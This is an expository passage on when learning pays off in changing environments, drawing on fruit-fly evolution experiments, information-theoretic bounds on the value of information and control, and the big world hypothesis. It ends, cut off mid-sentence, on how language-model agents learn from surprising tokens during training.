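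Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add that the frequency of an event matters as well as its reliability, and that predictions should include what the animal gives up while it learns. Few experiments test these ideas directly. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved fly populations during the pandemic shutdown, according to the *experimental evolution of cognition* page on the Cognition on the Wing website, so researchers can no longer re-examine those flies.

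### Fruit flies that evolved to learn

The best-known experiment of this kind began in Switzerland with 2,000 wild flies. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes how he and Tadeusz Kawecki kept eight experimental and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. Every generation went through three periods of three hours:

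1. The flies could lay eggs on an orange jelly or a pineapple jelly. In the experimental populations, one of the two contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid.
2. The flies received fresh jellies without quinine.
3. They received fresh jellies again, and the researchers bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid on the fruit that had not contained quinine in the first period.

The quinine was in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered ones, so an inherited preference for either fruit would help in one generation and hurt in the next. A fly that remembered which fruit had tasted bitter would leave more offspring in every generation. The control flies never encountered quinine, so they had no bitter fruit to learn to avoid.

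At the start, quinine in the first period had no detectable effect on where flies laid eggs later. From about generation 15 of the 51-generation experiment, the experimental flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. They learned faster than control flies, changing their preference after one 45-minute session with quinine instead of three to five. They also remembered for longer, still avoiding the fruit three hours after training, while control flies showed no effect after two hours. With enough training, both groups reached the same level. The experimental flies also learned about apple and tomato, which their ancestors had not met in the experiment.

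Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 learning gave the experimental flies a 15% advantage in fitness (the number of offspring that go on to breed). They used the geometric mean, the right average when a population multiplies by a different factor in each generation. The original flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple whatever happened, which gives a geometric mean of √(0.58 × 0.42), or 49%, on the right fruit. A 15% advantage raises this to about 57%, so learning evolved even though the flies still often chose the wrong fruit.

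### Why learning evolved in a constant world

The simple threshold implies that learning should not evolve if the same response is always right. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested this by breeding flies for 47 generations, some populations only from eggs laid on pineapple and others only from eggs laid on orange. In half the populations, the other fruit contained quinine during an initial period, so the flies could learn to avoid it. Flies in the rest could rely only on an inherited preference.

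By generation 46, only the flies that had the chance to learn responded to quinine. This happened because a fixed response can be poor even in a perfectly predictable world. The original flies laid only 42% of their eggs on pineapple, and after 46 generations no surviving population laid more than 52% there without training. In the threshold, q is the success rate of the fixed response the animal actually has, which may succeed much less often than the best possible one. Mery and Kawecki expected the benefit of learning to vanish if the inherited preference ever approached 100%, but they doubted that it could.

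Learning also changed how quickly the inherited preference evolved, speeding up the shift towards pineapple and slowing the shift towards orange. It remains unexplained why flies whose ancestors had been trained to avoid orange barely changed their preference three to six hours after meeting bitter orange, but responded strongly to bitter pineapple. The evidence that these flies had become better learners therefore comes mainly from their response to bitter pineapple, which their ancestors had never needed to learn to avoid.

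Selection for learning does not always succeed. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* describes an attempt to breed flies that remembered which of two odours came with sugar. The researchers trained hungry flies, let them choose an arm of a Y-shaped maze, and tested the successful ones again four hours later before letting them mate. The selected flies scored about the same as the controls throughout, though the way they climbed changed. The experiment lasted ten generations, which may have been too few, since Mery and Kawecki's flies needed about 15 to show a consistent difference.

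### What learning costs an animal

The ability to learn can put an animal at a disadvantage even if the animal never uses it. Mery compared five populations that had evolved better learning with five that had not. He put ten eggs from each population in a vial with ten eggs from a common competitor, a white-eyed laboratory strain. With plenty of yeast, larvae from both groups survived equally well. With less than half as much yeast, the good learners did worse than the others, and at the lowest level of yeast they did no better than the laboratory strain, which carries a harmful mutation. The difference remained when he crossed the populations with each other, so inbreeding was not the cause.

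During the evolution experiment, the researchers raised the larvae at low density with plenty of food, so this disadvantage probably had little effect on the good learners as they evolved. Wild flies lay many eggs on small pieces of fruit, so the disadvantage would affect them more, and they would need a larger benefit from learning to offset it.

Using the ability to learn can also reduce how many eggs a fly lays. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) made flies learn something new every day for 24 days by switching the quinine between the two fruits, and kept them short of food overnight. From about day 12, good learners laid fewer eggs than flies from the same populations that had nothing to learn. The training did not affect poor learners' egg-laying. The decline was strong in only two of the five populations, but none of the five kept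 both its learning score and its egg-laying high to the end.

The flies may have laid fewer eggs because learning uses energy, or because flies that had learned to avoid each fruit in turn ended up avoiding both. But the populations that lost the most eggs learned best, when they should have learned worst if confusion were the main cause. Either way, this is an ongoing loss like d in the threshold, and it grows the more often the animal has to learn. Mery concluded that very frequent change within a lifetime might select against learning.

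Other studies find costs of different sizes:

- *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* reports that flies that had learned a task died 20% faster when starved than starved flies that had not. Well-fed flies ate much more after learning, and starved flies stopped forming the most expensive kind of memory.
- Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that long-lived flies learned almost 40% less well than others early in life, though the difference disappeared with age.
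- *What are the costs of learning* describes parasitic wasps that learned quickly after fewer than ten generations of selection. Their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps, and the costs were modest.
- According to *The quick are the dead*, pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. It also cites male worms that survived less well after selection for learning but fathered more offspring.

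Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason fruit flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could. *Nematode mind* cautions that two traits can be negatively related for reasons other than competition for the same resources. The fly experiments also measured the benefits of learning in eggs on the right fruit, but its drawbacks in survival among hungry larvae or in eggs laid per day. Because these units differ, nobody can calculate how variable a fly's world must be for learning to be worthwhile.

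### When a forager should learn

*Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) simulates animals that search for patches of food and use up each patch as they eat. An animal leaves a patch when the next unit of food takes too long to find. One type inherits a fixed limit on this waiting time, which the researchers set to the best value for its world. The other adjusts its limit based on the patches it has visited. Learning carries no built-in penalty, but an animal that samples more patches spends more time travelling and may leave a good one too early. Each type's score is the food it gathers in a season of 4,000 steps, averaged over 2,000 animals, so the benefits and drawbacks of learning are measured in the same unit.

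If the average amount of food stayed constant, learning had no value, because the inherited limit was already right. Learning became more valuable as the change over the season became steeper, and less valuable as finding food became more a matter of luck, because each patch then gave a poorer estimate of how much food was around. Differences between patches made it more useful to judge each one, but also made the average harder to learn. Learners did best to rely on recent patches when food changed quickly and on a longer record when luck played a large part. The Kalman filter similarly gives new observations more weight when volatility is high and less when noise is high.

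Eliassen and colleagues give the example of an arctic fox. In early spring it may live on the occasional reindeer that has starved to death, and it has little reason to predict where the next one will die. A few months later, the fox eats eggs and chicks on a bird cliff, where food is frequent and varies in a more regular way over time and from place to place.

Learning was often easiest in worlds where it helped least. When food changed little over the season, an animal could estimate the average most accurately, but a fixed limit also worked well. Learning helped when food became more plentiful, because the animal could explore while it had little to lose and use the results later. When food declined, exploration took up the richest part of the season, and the best fixed limit did better than learning. Two equally unpredictable worlds can therefore differ in whether learning helps, depending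 on when the animal has to make its mistakes.

### Evolved agents that benefit from some randomness

Randomness can also improve what evolution produces when the agents do not learn. Lakhman and Burtsev (2012), in *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, simulated a world described by eight bits. An agent could change one bit per step, and it earned a reward for reaching a goal, which meant changing particular bits in a particular order. After each success, the reward for that goal fell to zero and took 30 steps to recover, so a good agent had to move between goals. A neural network controlled each agent, and evolution shaped the network over 5,000 generations of 250 agents.

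In some of the worlds, each bit had a 0.85% chance of changing by itself at every step. That comes to about 17 unexpected changes in a life of 250 steps, and 0.57 bits of entropy per step. Agents that evolved with these disturbances collected more reward than those that evolved without them, and they usually had a wider range of behaviour. Lakhman and Burtsev suggest that disturbances favoured agents that could reach goals from many starting positions. When they increased the chance of random changes, performance dropped sharply, because no strategy could work with such frequent interruptions. They do not give figures for this decline, so the point at which randomness stopped helping is unknown.

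Each agent's network connections stayed the same throughout its life. The agents evolved short-term memory, in which activity circulating in the network let an agent act differently in the same state depending on what it had just done. The result fits the pattern that learning helps at intermediate levels of change, but here the randomness benefited evolution over many lifetimes.

### The most that information can be worth

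The threshold depends on drawbacks of learning that are hard to measure, but information theory gives an upper limit on the benefit. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, calculated how fast gamblers could grow their money if they received tips over an unreliable wire. He found that the tips could raise the growth rate by at most the mutual information between the tips and the results. In 2010 Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann applied the idea to populations of organisms, which also grow multiplicatively.

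Suppose a plant's seeds come in two forms. One grows only in wet years and the other only in dry years. Seeds of the right form leave k offspring each, and the others die. A year is wet with probability p, and a share x of the seeds has the wet form. The population then multiplies by kx in a wet year and by k(1 − x) in a dry one. Its average growth, measured in doublings per year, is

log₂ k + p log₂ x + (1 − p) log₂(1 − x).

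The last two terms add up to minus the average surprise of an agent that gives "wet" a probability of x. Their sum is largest when x = p, where it equals −H(p), so without a forecast the plants do best by matching their mixture of seeds to the odds. Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* lists real examples, including bacterial populations in which a few cells survive antibiotics, and cancer cells that tolerate drugs.

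If plants always knew the coming year's weather, they would make every seed the right form, and their population would double log₂ k times a year. Perfect information therefore adds H(p) doublings a year, which multiplies yearly growth by 2 to the power H(p). An imperfect forecast removes only part of that entropy, so it adds only the mutual information between the forecast and the weather. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* gives the same result for seeds that either germinate or stay dormant.

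| Probability of the commoner kind of year | Entropy (bits) | Most that information can multiply yearly growth by | Largest share of offspring worth giving up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 1.65 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 1.38 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 1.06 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 1.01 | 0.8% |

The last column gives the limit as a threshold. If the ability to use a forecast reduces a plant's offspring by 10%, then even a perfect forecast is not worth having once p exceeds about 0.978. A small gain may still matter over many generations, since a population that grows 1.06 times as fast as its rival each year doubles in size relative to that rival in about 12 years.

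These limits hold under several conditions. Information helps less, for example, if seeds of the wrong form survive. Suppose half the years are wet, and each seed of the right form leaves four offspring while each seed of the wrong form leaves two. A population with half its seeds in each form triples every year, and one with a perfect forecast quadruples. Information therefore multiplies growth by 1.33, instead of the 2 it would if seeds of the wrong form died.

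The mutual-information limit also assumes that every seed gets the same forecast. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) prove in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that when organisms sense their surroundings separately, the signal is worth more on average than its mutual information, because those that happen to get a better signal leave more offspring. Suppose again that half the years are wet, but seeds of the wrong form die. A shared forecast that is right 90% of the time multiplies growth by about 1.45. If each seed instead gets its own independent forecast of the same accuracy, 90% of the seeds are right every year. This multiplies growth by 1.8, still less than the factor of 2 that perfect information would give.

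The entropy limit also assumes that plants without a forecast already hedge as well as possible. If their mixture does not match the odds, a forecast can also make up for that mismatch, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures. Mery and Kawecki's constant world had no entropy because pineapple was always the right choice, yet flies that laid 42% of their eggs on pineapple could have left 2.4 times as many offspring by choosing perfectly.

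Finally, the limit applies only to growth that multiplies. An agent that adds up its rewards can gain far more from information in a predictable world if the rare events carry high stakes. Suppose an alarm is silent 99% of the time, and an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting silence and 99 for correctly predicting the alarm. Always predicting silence earns an average of 0.99 per turn, as does always predicting the alarm. An agent that always knows what is coming earns 1.98, twice as much, although the alarm has an entropy of only 0.081 bits.

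## How much of the unpredictability must the agent be able to perceive?

An agent can learn only from variation that reaches its senses. A lamp that switches at random behind a wall may have an entropy of 1 bit per look, but an agent on the other side of the wall learns nothing from it. Let W be the state of the world, S what the agent's senses report, and M what the agent keeps in memory. If the agent has no other access to the world,

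I(W; M) ≤ I(W; S) ≤ min(H(W), C),

where C is the capacity of the senses, the most information one reading can carry. The first inequality is the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The second holds because a reading cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, or carry more than the sense can transmit.

A thermometer that shows only "hot" or "cold" gives at most 1 bit of information per reading. If there are 16 equally likely temperatures, the entropy is 4 bits, so a reading leaves at least 3 bits of uncertainty on average. In a world with only two temperatures, a thermometer with 16 marks also gives at most 1 bit per reading.

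These limits are theorems, so they apply to animals, robots and neural networks. But C limits a single reading, and an agent can take many. If the world stays still, averaging noisy readings reduces the error. More readings don't help if two states of the world always produce the same readings, a problem reinforcement-learning researchers call perceptual aliasing. A robot with a black-and-white camera will never learn that a red lamp and an equally bright green one mean different things, however long it watches them.

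An agent must also be able to interpret what it senses. In *An informational study of the evolution of codes…*, Burgos and Polani (2015) consider agents whose sensors misreport a two-state world 1% of the time, so each sensor carries 0.919 bits about the world's state. One agent also receives a message from one of two others, without knowing which. The message raises the agent's total to 0.979 bits if both senders use the same code, but adds nothing if they use opposite codes.

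Ramicic and Bonarini (2021) argue in *Uncertainty Maximization in Partially Observable Domains* that learning depends on both how much entropy the world contains and how much of it reaches the learning algorithm. They trained agents on 32 Atari games. Before each learning step, their method compared two successive frames and blanked out the parts where nothing moved. Agents trained this way learned significantly faster than otherwise identical agents that saw whole frames.

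The blanking depends only on the two frames, so it cannot have added information. The gain must have come from how the network used its input, just as a language model may fail to use information in its prompt. An agent that perceives more therefore won't necessarily learn more. The experiment also doesn't measure how much entropy the agents perceived, so it only loosely supports the general argument.

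### A pattern looks random to an agent that forgets it

An agent cannot perceive a pattern that takes longer to unfold than it can remember. Crutchfield and Feldman proved that it mistakes such a pattern for randomness, just as the alternating lamp seems random to an agent with no memory.

The total cost of forgetting is the excess entropy, the number of bits that the past carries about the future:

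E = (h₀ − h) + (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + …,

where h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the entropies of the next look for an agent that remembers zero, one or two earlier looks, and h is the entropy that remains with unlimited memory. E is also the extra surprise, in total, that an agent suffers if it knows the rules of a pattern but has lost its place in it. The table applies this to four lamps, with all figures in bits.

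| Lamp | No memory | One look | Two looks | Unlimited memory | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On at random half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates between on and off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random, but never off twice in a row | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Random for two looks, then on only if exactly one of those two was on | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 2 |

The true randomness of the last two lamps is the same, but an agent needs different amounts of memory to predict them. One look in every three at the last lamp is perfectly predictable, but an agent that remembers only one look can't distinguish the lamp from a fair coin, so it would seem to offer nothing to learn. An agent that gives up on apparently random things could abandon this lamp because it has too little memory.

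An observer also needs time to find its place in a repeating pattern. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) compares three repeating patterns of five symbols, all with an excess entropy of 2.32 bits. The observer needs 2.4 symbols on average to find its place in 11000, 2.8 in 10000 and 3.2 in 10101.

The opposite mistake is to assume more memory than the observations support. An agent that watches the last lamp in blocks of three looks measures 2.918 bits of entropy per block. If it wrongly assumes that it already knows its place in the pattern, it subtracts the pattern's 2 bits of memory, divides by three and gets 0.31 bits per look, less than half the true figure. The lamp then seems more predictable than it is. Crutchfield and Feldman compare this error to overfitting, in which a model fits structure that isn't there.

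Their theorems assume an observer that knows exactly how often each sequence occurs. A real agent has to estimate these frequencies, and 20 on-or-off observations can form more than a million different sequences. A longer memory therefore needs far more data, and the world may change before the agent has collected it. Even with unlimited data, Shannon's coding theorem implies that an observer cannot predict a source as well as possible if the source produces more entropy per step than the observer's senses can carry.

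### Dividing a limited capacity

An agent that cannot take in everything must leave something out. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon introduced, gives the best choice in a simple case. Suppose three lamps vary in brightness independently, following bell curves with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25. The agent wants to describe all three with the smallest total squared error. Spending R bits on a lamp reduces its squared error from its variance to

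variance × 2^(−2R),

so each full bit cuts the error to a quarter. The agent should always spend its next fraction of a bit on the lamp with the largest remaining error. It starts with the first lamp, whose error falls from 4 to 1 after 1 bit. The first two lamps are now level, and the agent divides further bits equally between them. The third lamp gets nothing until the other two errors have fallen to 0.25.

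This method is called reverse water-filling. If the permitted error per lamp is D, a lamp gets ½ log₂(variance/D) bits when its variance exceeds D, and none otherwise. With D = 0.5, the three lamps get 1.5, 0.5 and 0 bits.

| Total capacity (bits) | Permitted error per lamp | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Bits for variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
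| 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An agent with 2 bits of capacity does best to ignore the third lamp completely, even though the lamp varies. In this example, how much a source must vary to be worth noticing depends on how much the other sources vary and on the agent's capacity.

The formula is exact for independent bell-curve sources if the agent may encode long runs of readings together. It is only an analogy for learning, because it allocates bits to reproduce the signal. A television showing static would have the largest variance in the room and get the most bits, although the agent could learn nothing from it.

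Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, replace the goal of reproducing the signal with the goal of earning reward. They treat an agent's policy as a compressed description of its situation. A robot that serves 100 equally likely shelves needs 6.6 bits to know which one it is facing. If the only choice is whether to turn left or right, the action needs to carry at most 1 bit. Among policies that earn the same reward, Still and Precup prefer the one whose actions carry the least information about the state. The best policy then chooses action a in state x with a probability proportional to

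p(a) × e^(Q(x, a)/λ),

where p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall, Q(x, a) is the reward it expects to follow, and λ is the price of information. When λ is high, the agent settles into a few habitual actions. When λ is close to zero, it picks the best action in every state.

### When it is not worth looking

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed the theory of rational inattention, in which people pay attention as if taking in information carried a penalty proportional to the mutual information between what they notice and the state of the world. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that this theory produces choices of the same mathematical form as Still and Precup's policy.

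Suppose the world is in one of two states, and an agent earns 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. Attention costs λ for every nat of uncertainty it removes, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Let p be the agent's confidence in its answer. Raising p slightly increases the expected payoff at a rate of 1 and the cost at a rate of λ ln(p/(1 − p)). The agent should stop when these rates are equal, which gives

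p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)).

With λ = 0.5, this is 0.881. An agent that starts out less confident than that should look until it is 88.1% sure of one state or the other, while one that starts out more confident should not look at all, because the extra certainty would not be worth the effort.

| Initial probability of the likelier state | Entropy (bits) | Information worth buying (bits) | Payoff without looking | Payoff after paying for attention |
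|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.473 | 0.500 | 0.717 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.354 | 0.700 | 0.758 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.195 | 0.800 | 0.813 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

In the last row, almost half a bit of unpredictability remains, and the agent is right to ignore it. The cut-off is 98% if the penalty for attention is 0.25 per nat and 73% if the penalty is 1 per nat.

This theorem covers a single choice, so it applies only by analogy to an agent that is learning something lasting. As with the payoff threshold for learning, information is worth more when the agent can reuse it. If the agent can use one answer for two choices, that answer is worth 2 instead of 1, and the cut-off at λ = 0.5 rises from 88% to 98%.

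### Do people pay attention this way?

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed people a screen of red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. Participants had no time limit, so anyone for whom attention took no effort could have counted the balls.

One experiment tested whether people adjust their attention in response to payoffs. If they do, adding an option can make them choose an existing one more often, because the new option may make it worth looking closely, and a closer look may show that an existing option is best. This could not happen if attention were fixed. The data strongly favoured adjustable attention. An earlier study, *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014), also found that people adjust their attention in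 simple cases.

Another experiment varied the reward for a correct choice. For 81% of participants, the results did not significantly conflict with the view that they weighed the benefits of attention against some cost. That cost varied widely between people and did not match Sims's formula. Participants typically responded to incentives less strongly than the formula predicts. In the two-state example, it predicts that doubling the payoff would raise accuracy from 88% to 98%.

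A third experiment changed how likely each state was at the start. Sims's formula implies that people should end up equally confident whatever their starting point, as long as they look at all. The evidence for this property, which produces the 88% cut-off, was mixed.

The formula failed most clearly when several states had the same payoffs. It assumes that the effort of telling states apart depends only on how much doing so changes uncertainty, so how similar two states look shouldn't matter. But people found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. The models that fitted best made similar states harder to tell apart and allowed a more flexible response to rewards. So there is good evidence that people ignore variation when noticing it isn't worth the effort, but not that the effort depends on entropy alone. The participants were also judging what was on a screen rather than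 learning how a world works.

### What an agent cannot perceive, it cannot control

Perception limits what an agent can do as well as what it can learn. In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must cancel. Suppose a greenhouse faces eight equally likely kinds of weather, and its heater has two settings. If, at either setting, each kind of weather produces a different temperature, even the best controller leaves at least 8/2 = 4 possible temperatures. In bits, 3 of disturbance minus 1 of response leaves at least 2 of variety in the temperature.

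More settings won't help if the controller cannot tell the kinds of weather apart. With eight settings and a sensor that shows only "cold" or "mild", the controller can match its response to at most 1 bit of the weather, so at least 2 bits of variation remain.

Ashby's law is a theorem if no single response cancels several disturbances, as thick insulation would. Ramicic and Bonarini point out that a learning agent also doesn't need a separate response for every disturbance, because it maps the world's endless variety onto a limited set of internal states. It only needs to tell apart situations that call for different actions.

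Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, allow for this kind of passive help. They prove that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

ΔH(closed) is the reduction in a system's entropy by a controller that observes it, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without observing it. ΔH(closed) can exceed ΔH(open) by at most I(X; C), the information the controller has about the system's state, so each bit of information allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction.

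Suppose a lamp is on half the time, and an agent can only leave it alone or flip it. Flipping an unseen lamp leaves it just as random, so ΔH(open), the entropy reduction possible without perception, is zero. An agent that sees the lamp perfectly can always leave it off, which removes the full bit of entropy. If the agent instead relies on an indicator that is wrong 1% of the time, its best policy leaves the lamp on 1% of the time, with an entropy of 0.081 bits. The reduction is 0.919 bits, which equals the information the indicator gives about the lamp. An agent with an "off" button could remove the full bit without seeing the lamp.

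Touchette and Lloyd also consider chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If every available action doubles the uncertainty about the system's position at each step, a controller must gain at least 1 bit of information per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. For example, to keep the system within a band 0.01 wide, it must locate the system to within 0.005 at each step.

The bound is reliable for a single step. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak and can fail for some strategies, because it omits the controller's memory of earlier measurements. Other researchers have extended the one-step result to more general cost functions, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a related theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow.

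The theorem doesn't cover how an agent learns which action to take. A newcomer may see the lamp perfectly and still flip it at the wrong times. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, defines an efficiency for controllers, and a controller is optimal when each bit of information it gathers reduces the system's entropy by one bit. Learning could be interpreted as raising this efficiency, but that isn't part of the proof. Low entropy is also necessary but not sufficient for control, since a lamp that is always off has the same entropy as one that is always on.

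### When the world is bigger than the agent

An agent may be able to sense everything around it but lack the capacity to store it all. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis in 2024. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it holds that in many decision problems the environment is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), an account of an earlier talk, adds that such an agent cannot represent the best policy. Methods that work for an agent with spare capacity may then fail. If the hypothesis is right, an agent does better to keep adapting to its current situation than to search for one permanent solution.

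How predictable a world is depends partly on how much the agent can remember. In a world of 1,000 lamps, each permanently on or off, an agent with unlimited memory would eventually know every lamp and have nothing left to learn. An agent that can store only 10 bits keeps meeting lamps that it has forgotten or never stored, so the unchanging world continues to surprise it.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's capacity as the most information its memory can hold about its past observations. The agent's error is the average KL divergence between the best prediction from the full history and the best prediction from its memory. For the alternating lamp, an agent with no memory has an error of 1 bit, equal to the randomness that Crutchfield and Feldman's forgetful agent perceives.

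The error provably splits into two parts. Forgetting is useful information about the future that the agent had but discarded. Implasticity is useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to store. Discarding something that will never matter again therefore adds no error. An agent that stops updating its memory forgets nothing more, but it keeps incurring implasticity error for as long as new observations would have helped it.

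Whether an agent with a small memory should keep learning depends on the order in which it meets things. If it meets the 1,000 lamps in random order, the ten it already remembers are as useful as any other ten, so it may as well stop learning. If it tends to return to lamps it has just passed, it should keep replacing old lamps in its memory with recent ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore want test worlds in which the best small agent never stops learning and extra capacity keeps improving performance. In one such world, ten times the capacity would cut the error to a tenth.

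The researchers' example is Rule 110, a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, yet the system can carry out any computation. The agent sees part of the row and has to predict what comes next. When the researchers used deeper neural networks as a stand-in for greater capacity, the error fell roughly as a power of depth, as they wanted. This shows that they can build a big world in a laboratory, but not how many practical problems resemble one.

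*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives an agent's limits from the fact that it is part of its environment. The agent is a program that runs inside that environment, as a machine built from cells could run inside a row of cells. Because it occupies a finite part of an unbounded environment, there are behaviours it cannot produce, however large it grows.

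They then propose a goal for the agent called interactivity, which is the length of the shortest program that could generate the agent's future behaviour minus the length of the shortest one that could do so given its past. Coin tosses score low because the past doesn't help to predict them, and endless repetition scores low because a short program can generate it even without the past. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so they use prediction errors instead. The score becomes the error of a predictor that has stopped learning minus the error of one that continues to learn.

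Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the choice of goal, since the score is zero when the predictor stops changing, so it doesn't establish that an agent with an ordinary task must keep learning forever.

In one experiment, agents had no outside world and observed only their own actions. An agent had to keep behaving in ways that its predictor could learn but had not yet learned. Policies built from deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, did this by producing a wave that kept changing. Adding layers raised their score a lot, but widening the layers helped only slightly. Deep networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. An agent with plenty of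 capacity may therefore still lose the ability to use it for new learning.

A small agent can still do something useful in a complex world. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarize a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues, in which how far a bounded agent falls short of the best unbounded one depends on the agent's size and the complexity of its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on the same underlying description of reality as they grow. If they do, an agent trained in a rich enough simulation could apply what it learned directly to the real world, with less need to keep adapting.

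The two hypotheses may conflict less than they seem to. Rule 110 fits in a table of eight entries, which a tiny agent could memorize. But to predict the row, the agent also needs to know the current values of cells it can't see, and finding the rule doesn't reveal them.

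## Do language-model agents learn and explore from surprise?

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its task, writes an action such as a terminal command, receives the environment's reply as text, and writes the next action. Most training happens before the agent starts work. The model first predicts huge amounts of text, then imitates recorded sessions, and finally earns rewards for solving tasks. Surprise plays a different role in each stage. After training, the model's weights normally stay fixed, so a surprising reply can affect the agent only through the text it reads.

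### Which tokens a model learns from

In the first stage, the loss on each token is its surprise. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 in 90 places and 0.1 in the other ten. The total surprise is 1.3 bits for the 90 easy tokens and 33.2 bits for the ten hard ones. The gradients on the correct tokens' scores add up to 0.9 for the easy tokens and 9 for the hard ones, so a tenth of the passage provides about nine-tenths of this training signal.

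Some hard-to-predict tokens, such as the digits of a phone number, teach a model nothing useful. Zhenghao Lin and colleagues tried to leave these out when training Rho-1, a model they published in 2024. They first trained a reference model on carefully chosen text. They then scored each token by its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model, and trained only on the highest-scoring tokens. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.5, the score is 2.32 bits. If both give the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.1, the score is zero. The subtraction roughly separates reducible surprise from noise. On mathematical text, Rho-1 matched a specialised model that had trained on about 30 times as many tokens. The method also drops tokens that neither model can predict yet but could learn to, so it depends on a reference model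 that already predicts text on the subject well.

In the final stage, the model learns from whether its attempts succeed. In 2025 Shenzhi Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of a model's choice of each token as it reasoned about mathematics problems. Most tokens were nearly certain, and a minority marked points where the reasoning could branch. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked as well as training on all of them, or better. This fits how policy-gradient methods work, since a nearly certain choice barely changes the model. The entropy here measures uncertainty in the model's choices, not how predictable its environment is.

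### Training makes the agent's choices less random

Reinforcement learning makes successful choices more likely, so policy entropy tends to fall as the model improves. In 2025 Ganqu Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the relationship closely:

performance = C − a × e^H,

where H is the policy entropy and the constants C and a depend on the model and its training data. Performance can then rise no higher than C − a, the value at which the model has no randomness left.

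An agent that explores by chance needs randomness in its choices. If it has a 0.1 probability of choosing the best command for a task on each attempt, it has an 81% chance of trying that command at least once in 16 attempts. If earlier training has cut the probability to 0.001, the chance falls to 1.6%, and the agent cannot learn from a command it never tries.

An agent can also explore without randomness, by choosing actions that test its hypotheses. Suppose a server won't start, and the agent thinks the cause is either a full disk or a blocked network port, with equal probability. Listing the free disk space would show which it is. An agent that always runs this command first has a policy entropy of zero, yet expects to gain 1 bit of information. Little and Sommer's planning agent also explored by calculation. Standard reinforcement learning keeps a single policy and no list of competing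 hypotheses, so it relies on random sampling to produce new attempts. Cui's formula describes that kind of training. An agent that can form and test hypotheses may keep exploring even when its choices are barely random.

An agent can also have low policy entropy without being able to predict its own behaviour. For example, an agent that uses the hundredth digit of π to choose a command will choose the same command every time, but it can't know which one until it calculates the digit.

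### Learning to predict the environment's replies

The imitation stage usually discards the agent's surprise about its environment. Engineers record a strong model solving tasks and train a smaller one on the recordings, but they compute the loss only on the strong model's words. They mask the environment's replies, since a deployed agent never has to write a terminal's output. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested a method called ActObs that removes the mask. Its loss is

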